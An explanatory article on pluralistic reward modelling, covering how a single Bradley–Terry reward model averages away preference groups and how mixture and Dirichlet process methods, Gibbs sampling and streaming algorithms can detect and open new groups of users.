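# How a reward model can detect and absorb preference groups it has never seen

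## Reward models and the problem of a new group

A reward model is a program that scores an AI system's answers by predicting which ones people will prefer. Developers fit it to people's comparisons of answers, then use its scores to train the system. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

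The usual procedure fits a single reward model to everyone's choices, but people disagree, often in systematic ways. A preference group is a set of people whose choices are well described by one shared reward function, such as people who like short answers or people who want every claim sourced. Some groups appear only after training, perhaps because a product has reached a new country or profession. The reward model then scores answers for people whose preferences were not represented in its training data.

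### How a reward model learns from comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), divides the training into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers written by people. Next they ask people to compare pairs of the model's answers and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally they adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The middle stage uses comparisons because people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct version to copy.

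The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and two answers a and b, it reads:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards split the choices 50–50. The better answer gets 73% of the choices when the reward gap is 1 and 90% when it is 2.2. Conversely, if people choose a with frequency p, the gap is ln(p / (1 − p)).

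Fitting a reward model means searching for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Each comparison adds a penalty of log(1 + exp(−(reward of the chosen answer − reward of the rejected answer))). The penalty is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and it grows steadily as the chosen answer falls further below. Because the penalty depends only on the difference between the two rewards, adding the same amount to every answer's reward for a given prompt does not change the predicted choices (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*).

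In the last stage, developers maximize the expected reward minus a penalty, which is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's answers have moved from those of a reference model. In the ideal solution, the probability of an answer is proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(r / τ), where r is the answer's reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that when τ is small, even a slight difference in reward can shift a lot of probability. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and their rewards differ by 0.66. At τ = 1, the trained model gives the higher-scoring answer 66% of the time. At τ = 0.1, it does so more than 99% of the time, so a modest error in the reward model can make the chatbot favor one answer almost every time.

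### What averaging does to two groups

The Bradley–Terry fit assumes that one reward function lies behind all the choices. Suppose instead that 70% of users favor short answers and 30% favor long ones, and that everyone picks their favorite kind 90% of the time. The pooled rate of choosing the short answer is then

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

and the fitted reward gap is ln(0.66 / 0.34), which also happens to be about 0.66. The true gaps are ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about +2.2, for the first group and −2.2 for the second. The single model predicts that any given user will pick the short answer 66% of the time, while every actual user does so either 90% or 10% of the time. It describes nobody. Nor does it recover the average of the users' reward gaps, which is 0.88. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, since the fit already matches the pooled rate exactly; Shen, Yao and colleagues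 (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove that a single Bradley–Terry model has an irreducible error in a mixed population.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that shapes people's choices but never reaches the reward model, most obviously who the person is. In its hypothetical example, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on everyone's pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps the majority a little and badly hurts the students who need the money. The paper also proves that a reward model trained on pooled feedback ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often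 people prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

A single reward model also loses information about how strongly people hold their preferences. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which 70% of users mildly prefer one option, with a reward gap of 1, and the other 30% strongly prefer the alternative. However strong the minority's preference is, the pooled rate of choosing the majority's option stays above 51%, so the fitted reward favors that option. This is true even when the minority's gap is −10, which makes the average gap across the population −2.3. It happens because the logistic curve is flat at its ends, so someone who picks an answer 99% of the time looks almost the same in a count of choices as someone who picks it 99.99% of the time. For normally distributed data, the paper shows that the pooled fit weights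 each user by the variance of their choices, so users with the firmest preferences count least. A small new community with strong views is therefore likely to have little effect on a single reward model.

Checking a reward model's predictions for the whole population may not reveal its errors about particular groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which two equally large groups choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model swaps the two probabilities. The model correctly predicts 0.5 for the whole population, but its prediction for each group is off by 0.6.

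### Mixture models and the fixed number of groups

One repair is to give each group its own reward function. A mixture model supposes that every person belongs to one of K hidden groups, where group k makes up a share w_k of the population and has its own reward gap between any two answers:

P(a preferred to b) = w_1 σ(gap_1) + w_2 σ(gap_2) + … + w_K σ(gap_K)

The data have no group labels, so the fitting procedure has to infer membership from each person's choices. In the example above, a newcomer starts with a 30% chance of belonging to the long-answer group. Each long answer the newcomer picks multiplies the odds by nine, because members of that group pick long answers nine times as often as members of the other. After one long choice the probability is 79%, and after two it is 97%. Expectation–maximization, a common fitting method, estimates memberships from the current reward functions,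 re-estimates the reward functions from those memberships, and repeats until neither changes much.

K is usually a hyperparameter, a setting that the developer chooses before training. Shen and colleagues treat it this way when they fit a mixture of this kind to chatbot comparisons, with shares that vary by prompt. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, criticize multi-reward methods in general because developers must specify the set of reward models in advance, and comparisons from previously unseen people typically call for a new model or retraining. The same problem arose earlier in research on learning rewards from demonstrated behavior. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, a 2020 paper on machines that may do one job in several ways, recommends expectation–maximization when the number of reward functions is known. When it is unknown,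 the paper uses a Dirichlet process mixture, which sets no limit on the number of groups and assigns newcomers to them by a rule called the Chinese restaurant process.

A fixed K does little harm with an unseen user, who may well fit a known group. It causes more trouble with an unseen group, whose pattern no known group fits. For example, someone might pick the short answer in exactly five of ten comparisons, perhaps because they care about sources rather than length. The two known groups explain this record equally badly, so the odds stay at 70 to 30 and the mixture model assigns the person to the group that prefers short answers. Yet the record is about 165 times as probable for a person indifferent to length as for a member of either group. Membership probabilities can't reveal this misfit because they only compare the known groups with one another, so a system also needs to test whether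 any of them fits well enough.

### Four events that can look alike

Such a test might flag several hundred accounts whose choices fit neither known group well. At least four different events could cause this, and they call for different responses.

The accounts may belong to new members of a known group who happened to make unusual early choices. This is common when each person has made only a few comparisons. Of 1,000 newcomers from the short-answer group who each judge five pairs, about 80 will pick the long answer two or more times by chance. If the system opens a new group for them, it fits a reward function to noise and serves them worse. It also removes their comparisons from their real group, leaving less data to fit that group's reward function.

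If a new group really has arrived, folding it into an existing one repeats the averaging error on a smaller scale. The shared reward function shifts toward the newcomers' preferences without matching them, and it fits the established members less well. If the newcomers are few, the shift may be too small to notice, and they keep receiving answers tuned to other people's preferences.

A known group may also have changed its mind. Individuals do change their answers. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison about 6–20% of the time on average. Some seemed to have simplified their reasoning to weigh fewer factors, while other participants' changes looked random. Models fitted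 to the least stable participants had error rates 5–16% higher than models fitted to the stable ones. The study followed individuals rather than groups, and allocating kidneys is very different from rating chatbot answers, but it shows that a changed answer can mean either a changed value or a tired participant. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2025 paper on fitting several reward functions at once, warns that clustering methods typically rely on stable groups, which real users may not form.

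If a reward model mistakes a change in an existing group's preferences for a new group, it keeps the old reward function even though nobody holds those preferences anymore. The same people then count twice, once for their current preferences and once for their old ones. Under a max-min objective, a training goal that maximizes the reward of the worst-off group, the obsolete group could even hold back improvements for real users. If the model instead mistakes a new group for a change in an old one, it overwrites a reward function that the old group's members still need.

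Finally, the group may be fake, made up of accounts that one person or organization controls and uses to imitate a real preference group. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that people can have an incentive to misreport their preferences even to a single pooled reward model, because doing so can move the result in their favor. A system that creates new groups adds to this incentive, because whoever runs the fake accounts could gain a separate reward function and whatever weight the developers give it. But rejecting suspicious groups risks silencing real people who looked suspicious only because they arrived together, through one employer or online forum.

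Research on data streams, where a classifier has to keep working as its inputs change, has terms for part of this problem. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) distinguishes concept drift, a change in the distribution of the data, from concept evolution, the appearance of a class on which no classifier was trained. It also recognizes recurring classes, which disappear and later return, as a seasonal group of users might. The parallel is only partial, because a classifier starts from labeled examples, while a preference group has to be inferred from choices. The terms also do not cover deliberate imitation. Lowering the threshold for opening a group catches more real new groups but also lets in more noise and more fakes.

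### Three positions

Researchers have taken three main approaches to the problem. The first adds a new group when people's choices fit no existing one. The second places every user on a continuum. In the methods that Halpern and colleagues describe, each person's reward function is a point in a shared low-dimensional space, which the system estimates from a handful of choices. The third keeps a small, fixed set of groups, so each group's reward function is based on plenty of data but may fit newcomers imperfectly.

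A team can combine these design choices. For instance, Shen and colleagues fit a fixed number of reward functions and then model each user's preferences as a weighted blend of them, creating a continuum from a small set of groups.

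## The case for letting the data open new groups

The mixture model in the previous section had to place every newcomer in one of its two known groups, even when neither fitted. Bayesian nonparametric methods can also create a new group. "Nonparametric" here means that the number of parameters can grow as data arrive. The best-known of these methods is the Dirichlet process mixture, which is appealing because developers do not have to guess in advance which groups will appear.

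### The Chinese restaurant process

Before looking at a newcomer's answers, the model needs a prior probability for each group the newcomer could join. The Chinese restaurant process (CRP) supplies these probabilities. If n users already belong to groups of sizes n_1, n_2 and so on, then:

P(the newcomer joins group k) = n_k / (n + α)

P(the newcomer opens a new group) = α / (n + α)

The name comes from an image of customers entering a restaurant with infinitely many tables. Each customer sits at an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or at an empty one with probability proportional to α. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (2011) credits the image to the mathematicians Pitman and Dubins, who were thinking of the seemingly infinite seating in San Francisco's Chinese restaurants.

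The concentration parameter α acts like a number of imaginary people in an otherwise empty group. With 999 existing users, a newcomer starts a new group with probability 1 in 1,000 if α is 1, and about 1 in 100 if α is 10.

A new group also needs a reward function, which the model draws from a prior called the base distribution. For a reward model, this might be a normal distribution over the weights that people give to length, politeness and sources. *Nested Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes* (2012) combines the two steps in one rule. The newcomer copies the parameters of a randomly chosen earlier user with probability n / (n + α), and otherwise draws new parameters from the base distribution. Large groups grow faster because they contain more people to copy.

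New groups appear less often as the population grows. The expected number of groups among n users is the sum of α / (α + i) for i from 0 to n − 1, which grows roughly like α·ln(n). For α = 1, the sum is about 7.5 groups at 1,000 users and 14.4 at a million, and each doubling of the population adds about 0.7 groups. Developers who expect many more small groups can use a variant such as the Pitman–Yor process.

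Although the CRP describes people arriving one at a time, their order does not affect the probability of the final grouping. Statisticians call this property exchangeability. Suppose α = 1 and there are three users, two of whom end up together. If those two arrive first, the second joins the first with probability 1/2 and the third opens a new group with probability 1/3. If the loner arrives second, the loner opens a new group with probability 1/2 and the last user joins the first with probability 1/3. The product is 1/6 in both cases. *Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2024) gives the general formula for the probability of a grouping of n users into K groups:

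α^K × (n_1 − 1)! × … × (n_K − 1)! / [α(α + 1)…(α + n − 1)]

The formula uses group sizes but not arrival dates, so a hundred like-minded accounts that sign up in one afternoon have the same prior probability of forming a group as a hundred that sign up over a year.

### Weighing a newcomer's answers

Once the newcomer has made some choices, the model multiplies each prior probability by the probability of those choices. For a known group, it uses the group's reward function. A new group has no reward function yet, so the model averages over every reward function that the base distribution allows. The result is the marginal likelihood. Since n + α appears in every term, it cancels out, leaving these weights:

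weight of group k = n_k × P(answers | reward function of group k)

weight of a new group = α × (average of P(answers | reward function) over the base distribution)

Dividing each weight by their total gives the probability of each group.

For example, suppose members of group A pick the answer with more sources 20% of the time, and members of group B 50% of the time. Group A has 900 members, group B has 99, and α is 1. The base distribution is uniform, so a new group's rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A newcomer makes ten comparisons and picks the answer with more sources every time.

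| Group | Size (or α) | Probability of the ten answers | Weight | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.2^10 ≈ 0.0000001 | 0.0001 | 0.05% |
| B | 99 | 0.5^10 ≈ 0.00098 | 0.0967 | 51.5% |
| New | 1 | 1/11 ≈ 0.091 | 0.0909 | 48.4% |

1/11 is the average of p^10 over all rates p between 0 and 1. A new group explains the answers about 93 times as well as group B does, but group B's size makes it 99 times as likely before the answers are considered. The chance of a new group is therefore about 48%. If the newcomer gives twenty such answers instead of ten, the chance rises to about 99.8%, because the extra ten answers divide group B's weight by 1,024 while the new group's weight only falls from 1/11 to 1/21.

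Larger known groups make it harder for a new one to open. If groups A and B were ten times larger, ten identical answers would leave the chance of a new group at about 9%, but four more would raise it above 50%. Dividing α by ten has the same effect as multiplying the group sizes by ten, because only the ratio of α to the group sizes matters. Raising α from 1 to 10 in the original example lifts the chance of a new group from 48% to 90%.

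The chance of opening a new group also depends on the base distribution. A Beta(5, 5) prior, which is bell-shaped around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15, makes extreme rates rare and lowers the chance from 48% to 10%. A Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which is U-shaped and favors rates near 0 and 1, raises it to about 65%. A developer who believes that most people have mild preferences will therefore need more evidence before recognizing a community with strong ones.

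Averaging over the base distribution also stops the model from opening a new group for every person. If a newcomer picks the answer with more sources in five of ten comparisons, that exact sequence has a probability of 1/1,024 under group B. Its probability under a new group is only 1/2,772, because the uniform prior puts much of its weight on rates that fit the sequence badly. The model would favor group B even if it had just one member.

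The same calculation applies to the person from the previous section who picked the short answer in five of ten comparisons. Suppose the two known groups have 700 and 300 members, and α is 1. The probability that this person belongs to a new group is only about 6% after ten comparisons, but it rises to 88% if they make twenty and pick the short answer in ten.

### Sorting everyone again with Gibbs sampling

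The calculation above assumes everyone else is already in the right group, but earlier assignments may be wrong. Ideally, the model would compare every possible grouping of the whole population. Even ten people can be grouped in 115,975 ways, so this is infeasible for a thousand.

Gibbs sampling moves through the possible groupings at random, visiting each in proportion to its probability. As Meilă and Chen (2012), in *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Generalized Mallows Models*, explain, exchangeability lets the program treat any person as if they had arrived last. In the collapsed version, the program averages over the groups' parameters and keeps track only of who belongs where. It works as follows:

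1. Start from any grouping, such as one that puts everyone together.
2. Take one person out of their group. If that leaves the group empty, delete it.
3. For each remaining group, calculate how probable this person's answers are, given the answers of the group's other members. Multiply by the number of those members.
4. For a new group, multiply α by the marginal likelihood of this person's answers.
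5. Divide these weights by their total, then draw the person's group at random with the resulting probabilities.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for everyone else. This completes one sweep.
7. Run many sweeps, discard the early ones that still reflect the starting point, and keep the groupings from the rest.

The random draw in step 5 matters because a program that always took the most probable group could get stuck in the first plausible arrangement.

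Repeated sweeps also help bring similar newcomers into the same group. Suppose the newcomer in the table has opened group C, and a second person then gives the same ten answers. Group C has only one member, but that member's answers put the probability of ten more identical answers at 11/21, or 52%. The second person joins group C with probability 74%, and the remaining 26% is split almost evenly between group B and another new group. On the next sweep, the first newcomer is more likely to stay in group C for the same reason.

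The output is a large collection of groupings. If 90% of them contain three groups, the model assigns a 90% probability to three groups. The share of groupings that put two people together estimates the probability that they belong to the same group. Researchers often collect these shares in a co-clustering matrix, because groups can vanish and reappear under new labels from one sweep to the next.

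Going through every user many times is slow, and streaming algorithms try to avoid it. Bradley–Terry reward functions also make the average in steps 3 and 4 harder to compute. The average has a simple formula when a group has a single rate with a uniform prior, but generally not when a reward function combines many features, so programs have to approximate it or keep an explicit reward function for each group.

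### Reward functions inferred from behavior

The closest precedents for reward models come from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behavior and infers a reward function that would explain it. The program usually learns from trajectories, or sequences of moves, rather than comparisons. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes one earlier method that estimated a separate reward function for each trajectory and another that sorted trajectories into groups but required the user to specify how many.

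Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, replaced the specified number of groups with a Dirichlet process mixture. Their program keeps an explicit reward function for each group. For each trajectory in turn, it proposes a group using the CRP. If the group is new, the program draws a reward function for it from the base distribution. It always accepts the proposal if the trajectory is at least as likely under the proposed group as under the current one. If the trajectory is only a third as likely, the program accepts the proposal a third of the time. It then adjusts each group's reward function to fit its members better. When a reward function has many features, a random draw will rarely suit the trajectory, so a new group may take a long time to open.

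The first test used an 8×8 grid, with three hidden reward functions that attached values to different regions. Choi and Kim compared their method, a Dirichlet process mixture, with expectation–maximization clustering limited to three, six or nine groups. They measured how much reward an agent would lose by acting on the inferred reward function instead of the true one. With few trajectories, both methods did about as well as fitting each trajectory separately. With more trajectories, both did better than separate fitting, and the Dirichlet process mixture did best.

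In the second test, three simulated drivers with different reward functions drove on a three-lane highway. The Dirichlet process mixture found between 3.1 and 3.3 groups on average, depending on the base distribution, and its average loss was about 0.35. Expectation–maximization had a loss of 4.53 when limited to three groups and 0.89 when limited to six. Three was the correct number, so the larger loss does not show the harm of setting the wrong number of groups. With that limit, expectation–maximization found only 2.2 groups on average, which suggests that it got stuck in poor solutions. Fitting each trajectory separately gave a loss of 0.52, so grouping helped, but much less than the comparison with expectation–maximization implies.

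Choi and Kim also handle trajectories that arrive after training. The earlier clustering method took a weighted average of the known reward functions, which assumes that the new trajectory comes from the same population. Choi and Kim instead assign a prior probability of α / (α + M) to a novel reward function, where M is the number of trajectories already seen. In the highway experiment, the loss for a new trajectory was about 0.31, compared with 0.41 when they fitted that trajectory alone.

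In July 2026, Katupilla and Lakshminath published a new implementation of this approach in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*. They tested it on a 10×10 grid with colored objects. Ten trajectories came from an agent that sought red objects and avoided blue ones, and ten from an agent with the opposite preferences. The program recovered the two groups perfectly, scoring 1.0 on the adjusted Rand index, where a score of about 0 means the grouping is no better than chance. However, its estimates of the reward weights were no more accurate than those of a method that fitted one reward function to all the trajectories. Its average error was 1.36, against 1.19 for the single-function method. Katupilla and Lakshminath caution that the two errors measure somewhat different things, but a perfect grouping still does not guarantee an accurate reward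 function for each group.

Adding a third agent, which sought black objects, lowered the index to between 0.48 and 0.58. The main grid happened to contain no blue objects, so the agent meant to seek blue only avoided red and often behaved like the black seeker. Katupilla and Lakshminath searched twenty random grids and found just one with all three colors, but the index there was 0.48. The program briefly found three groups, then kept merging the blue and black seekers because their paths overlapped. Trying values of α from 5 to 15 on the main grid did not help. A chatbot could face the same problem if two groups with different values chose the same answers to most of the prompts it showed them.

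The experiments also showed that the effect of α can depend on how long the program runs. After 300 sweeps on data with two true groups, every value of α from 1 to 5 gave three groups and an index of 0.46. An α of 7 gave four groups but a better index of 0.67, and an α of 10 lowered the index to 0.55. With α = 5, the program reached the perfect result after 500 sweeps. These comparisons used a single random seed, so they are weak evidence about which α is best. They show, however, that a program can settle temporarily on the wrong number of groups and appear to have finished.

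When Katupilla and Lakshminath divided the trajectories among sixteen processors to speed up the program, the index fell to 0.035. Each processor adjusted its reward functions slightly differently, so the merging step counted one group several times. They consider this a fixable engineering fault, but any company that sorts millions of users on many machines would have to solve it. Even on one machine, nonparametric clustering can take a lot of computation. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (2017) describes a worst case in which the method produces many groups with only a few demonstrations each, and the program must solve a separate learning problem for each group.

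Choi and Kim's reward functions were weighted sums of features, whereas modern reward models are neural networks. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021) brought the CRP to neural networks in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One shared network turns the state of the world into features, and each group has its own small linear function that computes a reward from them, so opening a group means adding a linear function rather than training a whole network. Because Gibbs-style sampling converges slowly with so many parameters, they used variants of expectation–maximization that sample each trajectory's group and then update the network.

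On 32×32 grids with complicated reward rules, this method lost less reward than Choi and Kim's. Bighashdel and colleagues then varied the true number of reward functions from one to six and compared their method with versions fixed at two or five groups. The fixed versions did worse when their number of groups was too high or too low, while the adaptive method was less sensitive to the true number. This is a fairer test of a fixed number than the highway experiment because the competing versions used the same neural network. With three true reward functions, values of α between 0.5 and 1 worked best. Imitation was worse outside that range, where higher values produced more groups and lower values produced fewer.

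### Groups in people's rankings

Other researchers have applied Dirichlet process mixtures to real people's preferences, mostly rankings. *Bayesian Nonparametric Plackett-Luce Models for the Analysis of Preferences* (Caron, Teh and Murphy, 2014) studies all 53,757 people who applied for Irish degree programs through the central admissions system in 2000, each of whom ranked up to ten of 533 programs. The Plackett–Luce model gives every program a positive weight. An applicant picks each program as first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then picks a second choice from the remaining programs in the same way, and so on. With only two options, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

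The wrong base distribution would have spoiled the analysis. Caron and colleagues' model allows an unlimited list of programs, and if each group's list were drawn independently from a smooth base distribution, no two groups would share a program. Any two applicants who had ranked even one program in common would then have to belong to the same group. Caron and colleagues solved this by linking all the groups to a common parent distribution, so that groups can share programs but weight them differently.

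They found 26 groups with more than ten members, without defining any groups beforehand. Most were easy to interpret because they reflected a subject, a location or both, such as computer science in Dublin and computer science elsewhere. Irish commentators had suspected that students chased prestige. If so, one group should have applied for both medicine and law, which have very high entry requirements, but applicants for the two subjects fell into separate groups.

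Caron and colleagues hoped to find small groups as well as large ones. They point out that an earlier study of the same data could not detect small groups because it chose the number of groups with a criterion that penalizes each extra one. But 25 of their own 26 groups had at least 1,225 members, or over 2% of applicants. The remaining group had 47 members, whose choices were so varied that the researchers labeled it "mixed."

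Meilă and Chen analyzed the same applications with a different ranking model and set α to 100 to encourage finer groups. Caron and colleagues had estimated α from the data and got values between 2 and 5. With α = 100, the CRP alone would produce an average of about 630 groups among that many applicants. One representative run produced 177, of which 114 contained a single person. But across four runs, only 23 to 27 groups had at least 1% of the applicants, close to the 25 large groups that Caron and colleagues found. The large groups thus seem fairly robust to the choice of α and ranking model, while the number of tiny groups depends heavily on those choices. A developer would not want to train a separate reward function for each single-person group.

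A more recent study, *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli, 2026), directly compares an open-ended number of groups with a fixed one. It uses the Mallows model, in which each group has a consensus ranking and a member's ranking becomes less probable the further it is from that consensus. The base distribution makes every consensus equally likely, so the marginal likelihood of any complete ranking of n items is exactly 1/n!, the same as for a random ordering. One person's ranking can therefore suggest a new group only by fitting the known groups badly. Positive evidence for the group comes from similar rankings by other people.

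They simulated 100 people in three groups of 50, 25 and 25, with 30 items to rank, and generated 30 datasets for each of two settings. In one, the program received roughly the top eight items on each person's list. In the other, it received about 30 pairwise comparisons per person, which is closer to the data used to train a reward model. The Dirichlet process mixture found the correct number of groups in 93% of the top-eight datasets and 87% of the pairwise datasets. Finite mixtures found it in 57% and 33%, but for these the researchers had to judge the number by looking for a bend in a plot, and in about a quarter of all cases they saw no clear bend.

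Much of that advantage disappeared when the finite mixture was given the true number of groups. In the datasets where the Dirichlet process mixture had found three groups, the two methods sorted people equally well, with adjusted Rand indices of about 0.79 for pairwise comparisons and 0.85 for top choices. This supports the nonparametric approach, since it lost almost no accuracy by having to infer the number of groups, but a developer who somehow knew the right number would gain little from using it.

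Zuccato and colleagues then used real movie ratings from 206 users of the recommendation site MovieLens. The Dirichlet process mixture gave about a 98% probability that there were two groups, which differed in average age and in their shares of women and students. The plot for the finite mixtures was ambiguous, with two, six and eight groups all looking reasonable. But when the researchers hid one preference per user and used each model to predict it, the Dirichlet process mixture and a finite mixture with two groups both gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.68.

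The concentration parameter in these experiments was very low, at 0.025 for the simulations and 0.007 for the movie ratings. Before any data are considered, those values imply an expected 1.1 groups among 100 people and 1.04 among 206, so finding two or three groups required substantial evidence. But Zuccato and colleagues warn that the method often overestimates the number of groups, especially when the concentration parameter is large, so their good results may be partly due to the low setting.

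### What developers still have to choose

The best argument for this approach is that a fixed list of groups reflects only what its designers knew when they wrote it, so it leaves out any group they did not plan for. *The nested Chinese restaurant process and Bayesian nonparametric inference of topic hierarchies* (2007) notes that with a CRP, the data determine how many groups there are, and later data can open new ones. A company entering a new country would not have to predict whether its users there will resemble existing users, or how many new kinds of preference they will bring. If the new users fit the old groups, the model can place them there.

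The approach also gives probabilities for the number of groups, their members and their reward functions. In the table above, the newcomer has a 52% chance of belonging to group B and a 48% chance of belonging to a new group. A system that had to choose one would treat the newcomer as a typical member of group B and predict a 50% chance that they pick the answer with more sources. Weighting both possibilities by their probabilities raises that prediction to 70%. The probabilities also show that another comparison would be useful, because the chance of a new group would rise to 63% if the newcomer picked the answer with more sources again and fall to 14% if not.

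Developers still have to choose α, or at least a prior for it. The studies in this section used fixed values from 0.007 to 100. Caron and colleagues estimated α from the data, which removes the need to pick one value but does not guarantee that the model will find the true number of groups.

More fundamentally, a base distribution can only produce reward functions that the model can express. If the only feature is length, someone who cares about sources may seem to have no clear preference. The model might open a new group for such people, but the group's reward function would still depend only on length, and the chatbot would keep leaving out the sources they want. Developers have to give the model features that can tell the groups apart, even though they don't have to foresee the groups themselves.

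## Opening groups while users arrive

The Gibbs sampler in the previous section goes through the whole population hundreds of times before its groupings settle. A deployed chatbot has to answer each new user within seconds, so it needs a method that updates its groups as people arrive, without starting again from the first user.

### What a single pass gives up

Suppose a service with a million users needs 500 sweeps to sort them into groups, as many as Katupilla and Lakshminath's program needed for a small grid world. One full run makes 500 million reassignments. Rerunning it after every arrival on the way to a million users would take about 250 trillion, while a method that assigns each person once makes only one million assignments. Watanabe, Choudhury and Hess (2026) raise the same problem in *Online Bayesian Inference for a Dirichlet Process Mixture of Binary Logit Models* for trip records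 collected by smartphone apps, where rerunning the estimation at every arrival takes more computation as the history grows.

The simplest alternative is a greedy pass, such as the sequential updating and greedy search algorithm that Crook, Gatto and Kirk (2019) explain in *Fast approximate inference for variable selection in Dirichlet process mixtures*. It calculates the same weights as in the previous section's table, but puts each new user in the group with the largest weight instead of drawing a group at random. It then updates that group's parameters and moves on to the next user, without ever revisiting the assignment.

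The greedy pass can go wrong. Suppose twenty people arrive who, like the table's newcomer, picked the answer with more sources in all ten of their comparisons. For the first, group B is narrowly more probable than a new group, so the greedy pass chooses group B. Group B is now larger, which makes the second slightly more likely to join it, and all twenty end up there. The next person makes eleven comparisons and picks the answer with more sources every time. The extra comparison makes a new group more probable than group B, so the greedy pass puts this person alone in group C.

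If the person with eleven answers had come first, group C would already have existed when the other twenty arrived, and all of them would have joined it. So the order of arrival determines whether these 21 people form one group, or one of them is alone in group C and the other twenty are misplaced in group B. The greedy pass never revisits earlier assignments, so it can't correct this mistake. A Gibbs sampler would correct it. Once group C exists, the next sweep would move the first of the twenty there with a probability of about 73%, and each move would make the next one more likely.

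Crook and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to repeat the pass over many random orderings of the data and keep the grouping that scores best. This works for a finished dataset such as their 5,157 tumor samples. A live service would have to store everyone's answers and keep repeating the passes, which brings back much of the work that a single pass was meant to avoid.

Other methods reconsider some earlier group assignments. *Sampling in Dirichlet Process Mixture Models for Clustering Streaming Data* (2022) describes a program that waits for a batch of data, runs several Gibbs sweeps on that batch alone, and lets groups split or merge after each sweep. Watanabe and colleagues go further by keeping many possible groupings at once. Each grouping, called a particle, has a weight that rises when it predicts the next choice well. In the example above, about 48% of the particles would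 open group C for the first newcomer. When the second newcomer gave the same ten answers, those particles would have predicted them almost four times as well as the rest, so their weights would rise.

As the weights concentrate on a few particles, the program copies the heavy ones and drops the light ones. It then runs a few Gibbs sweeps within each copy. This step, called rejuvenation, can move a choice made long ago to a different group. In simulations with 3,000 choices and 1,000 particles, Watanabe and colleagues got final estimates close to those of full inference. The program can also give a provisional estimate for the latest choice before rejuvenation finishes, so the user doesn't have to wait. However, it has to store every past assignment in every particle, so a million choices and 1,000 particles would require a billion stored assignments. The model also sorts choices, not people,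 so one traveler's trips can fall into several groups.

The concentration parameter α is harder to choose for a stream, because developers can't try several values on data that haven't arrived. *Adaptive Low-Complexity Sequential Inference for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models* (Tsiligkaridis and Forsythe, 2014) adjusts α as the data come in and proves that the number of groups then grows at most logarithmically. The method assumes normally distributed measurements, which are easier to average over than Bradley–Terry choices.

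### Adding a neural network when none fits

An early attempt to open groups of neural networks on the fly came from robot control. Nagabandi, Finn and Levine (2018), in *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained networks to predict how a simulated robot would move. The robot's condition could change without warning, for instance when a motor failed. Their method, MOLe, keeps a separate network for each condition, much as a reward model might keep a separate reward function for each preference group. It works as follows:

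1. Start with one network. Its initial weights come from earlier training on many conditions, which makes it possible to adapt the network to a new condition in a few small adjustments.
2. When new data arrive, calculate how well each network predicts them.
3. Multiply each result by a CRP prior, which here takes the sum of a network's past probabilities as its size.
4. Divide by the total to get each network's responsibility, the probability that it is the right one for these data.
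5. Adjust every network by one gradient step, scaled by its responsibility. For the same gradient, a network with a responsibility of 0.8 moves four times as far as one with 0.2.
6. Build a candidate network by adapting a copy of the initial weights to nearby data. If the candidate is more probable than every existing network, keep it and recalculate the responsibilities. Otherwise discard it.
7. Use the most likely network for the next prediction.

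MOLe uses fractional responsibilities instead of assigning each observation entirely to its most likely network, as a greedy pass would. An observation with a 60% chance of belonging to a network adds 0.6 to that network's size. *Streaming Inference for Infinite Non-Stationary Clustering* (2022) similarly avoids committing to one history of assignments. Each assignment in the CRP depends on all the earlier ones, so the method averages over the possible histories.

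But MOLe never revises a past responsibility. Every gradient step changes how well a network would have predicted the earlier data, but Nagabandi and colleagues ignore this to avoid storing those data. They also calculate the responsibilities and adjust the networks only once per time step, whereas the full procedure would alternate between the two until both settled. They call this a "crude simplification" and justify it by saying that successive time steps are likely to be similar. For a chatbot, that might hold within one person's session, but the next person to log in usually has no connection to the previous one.

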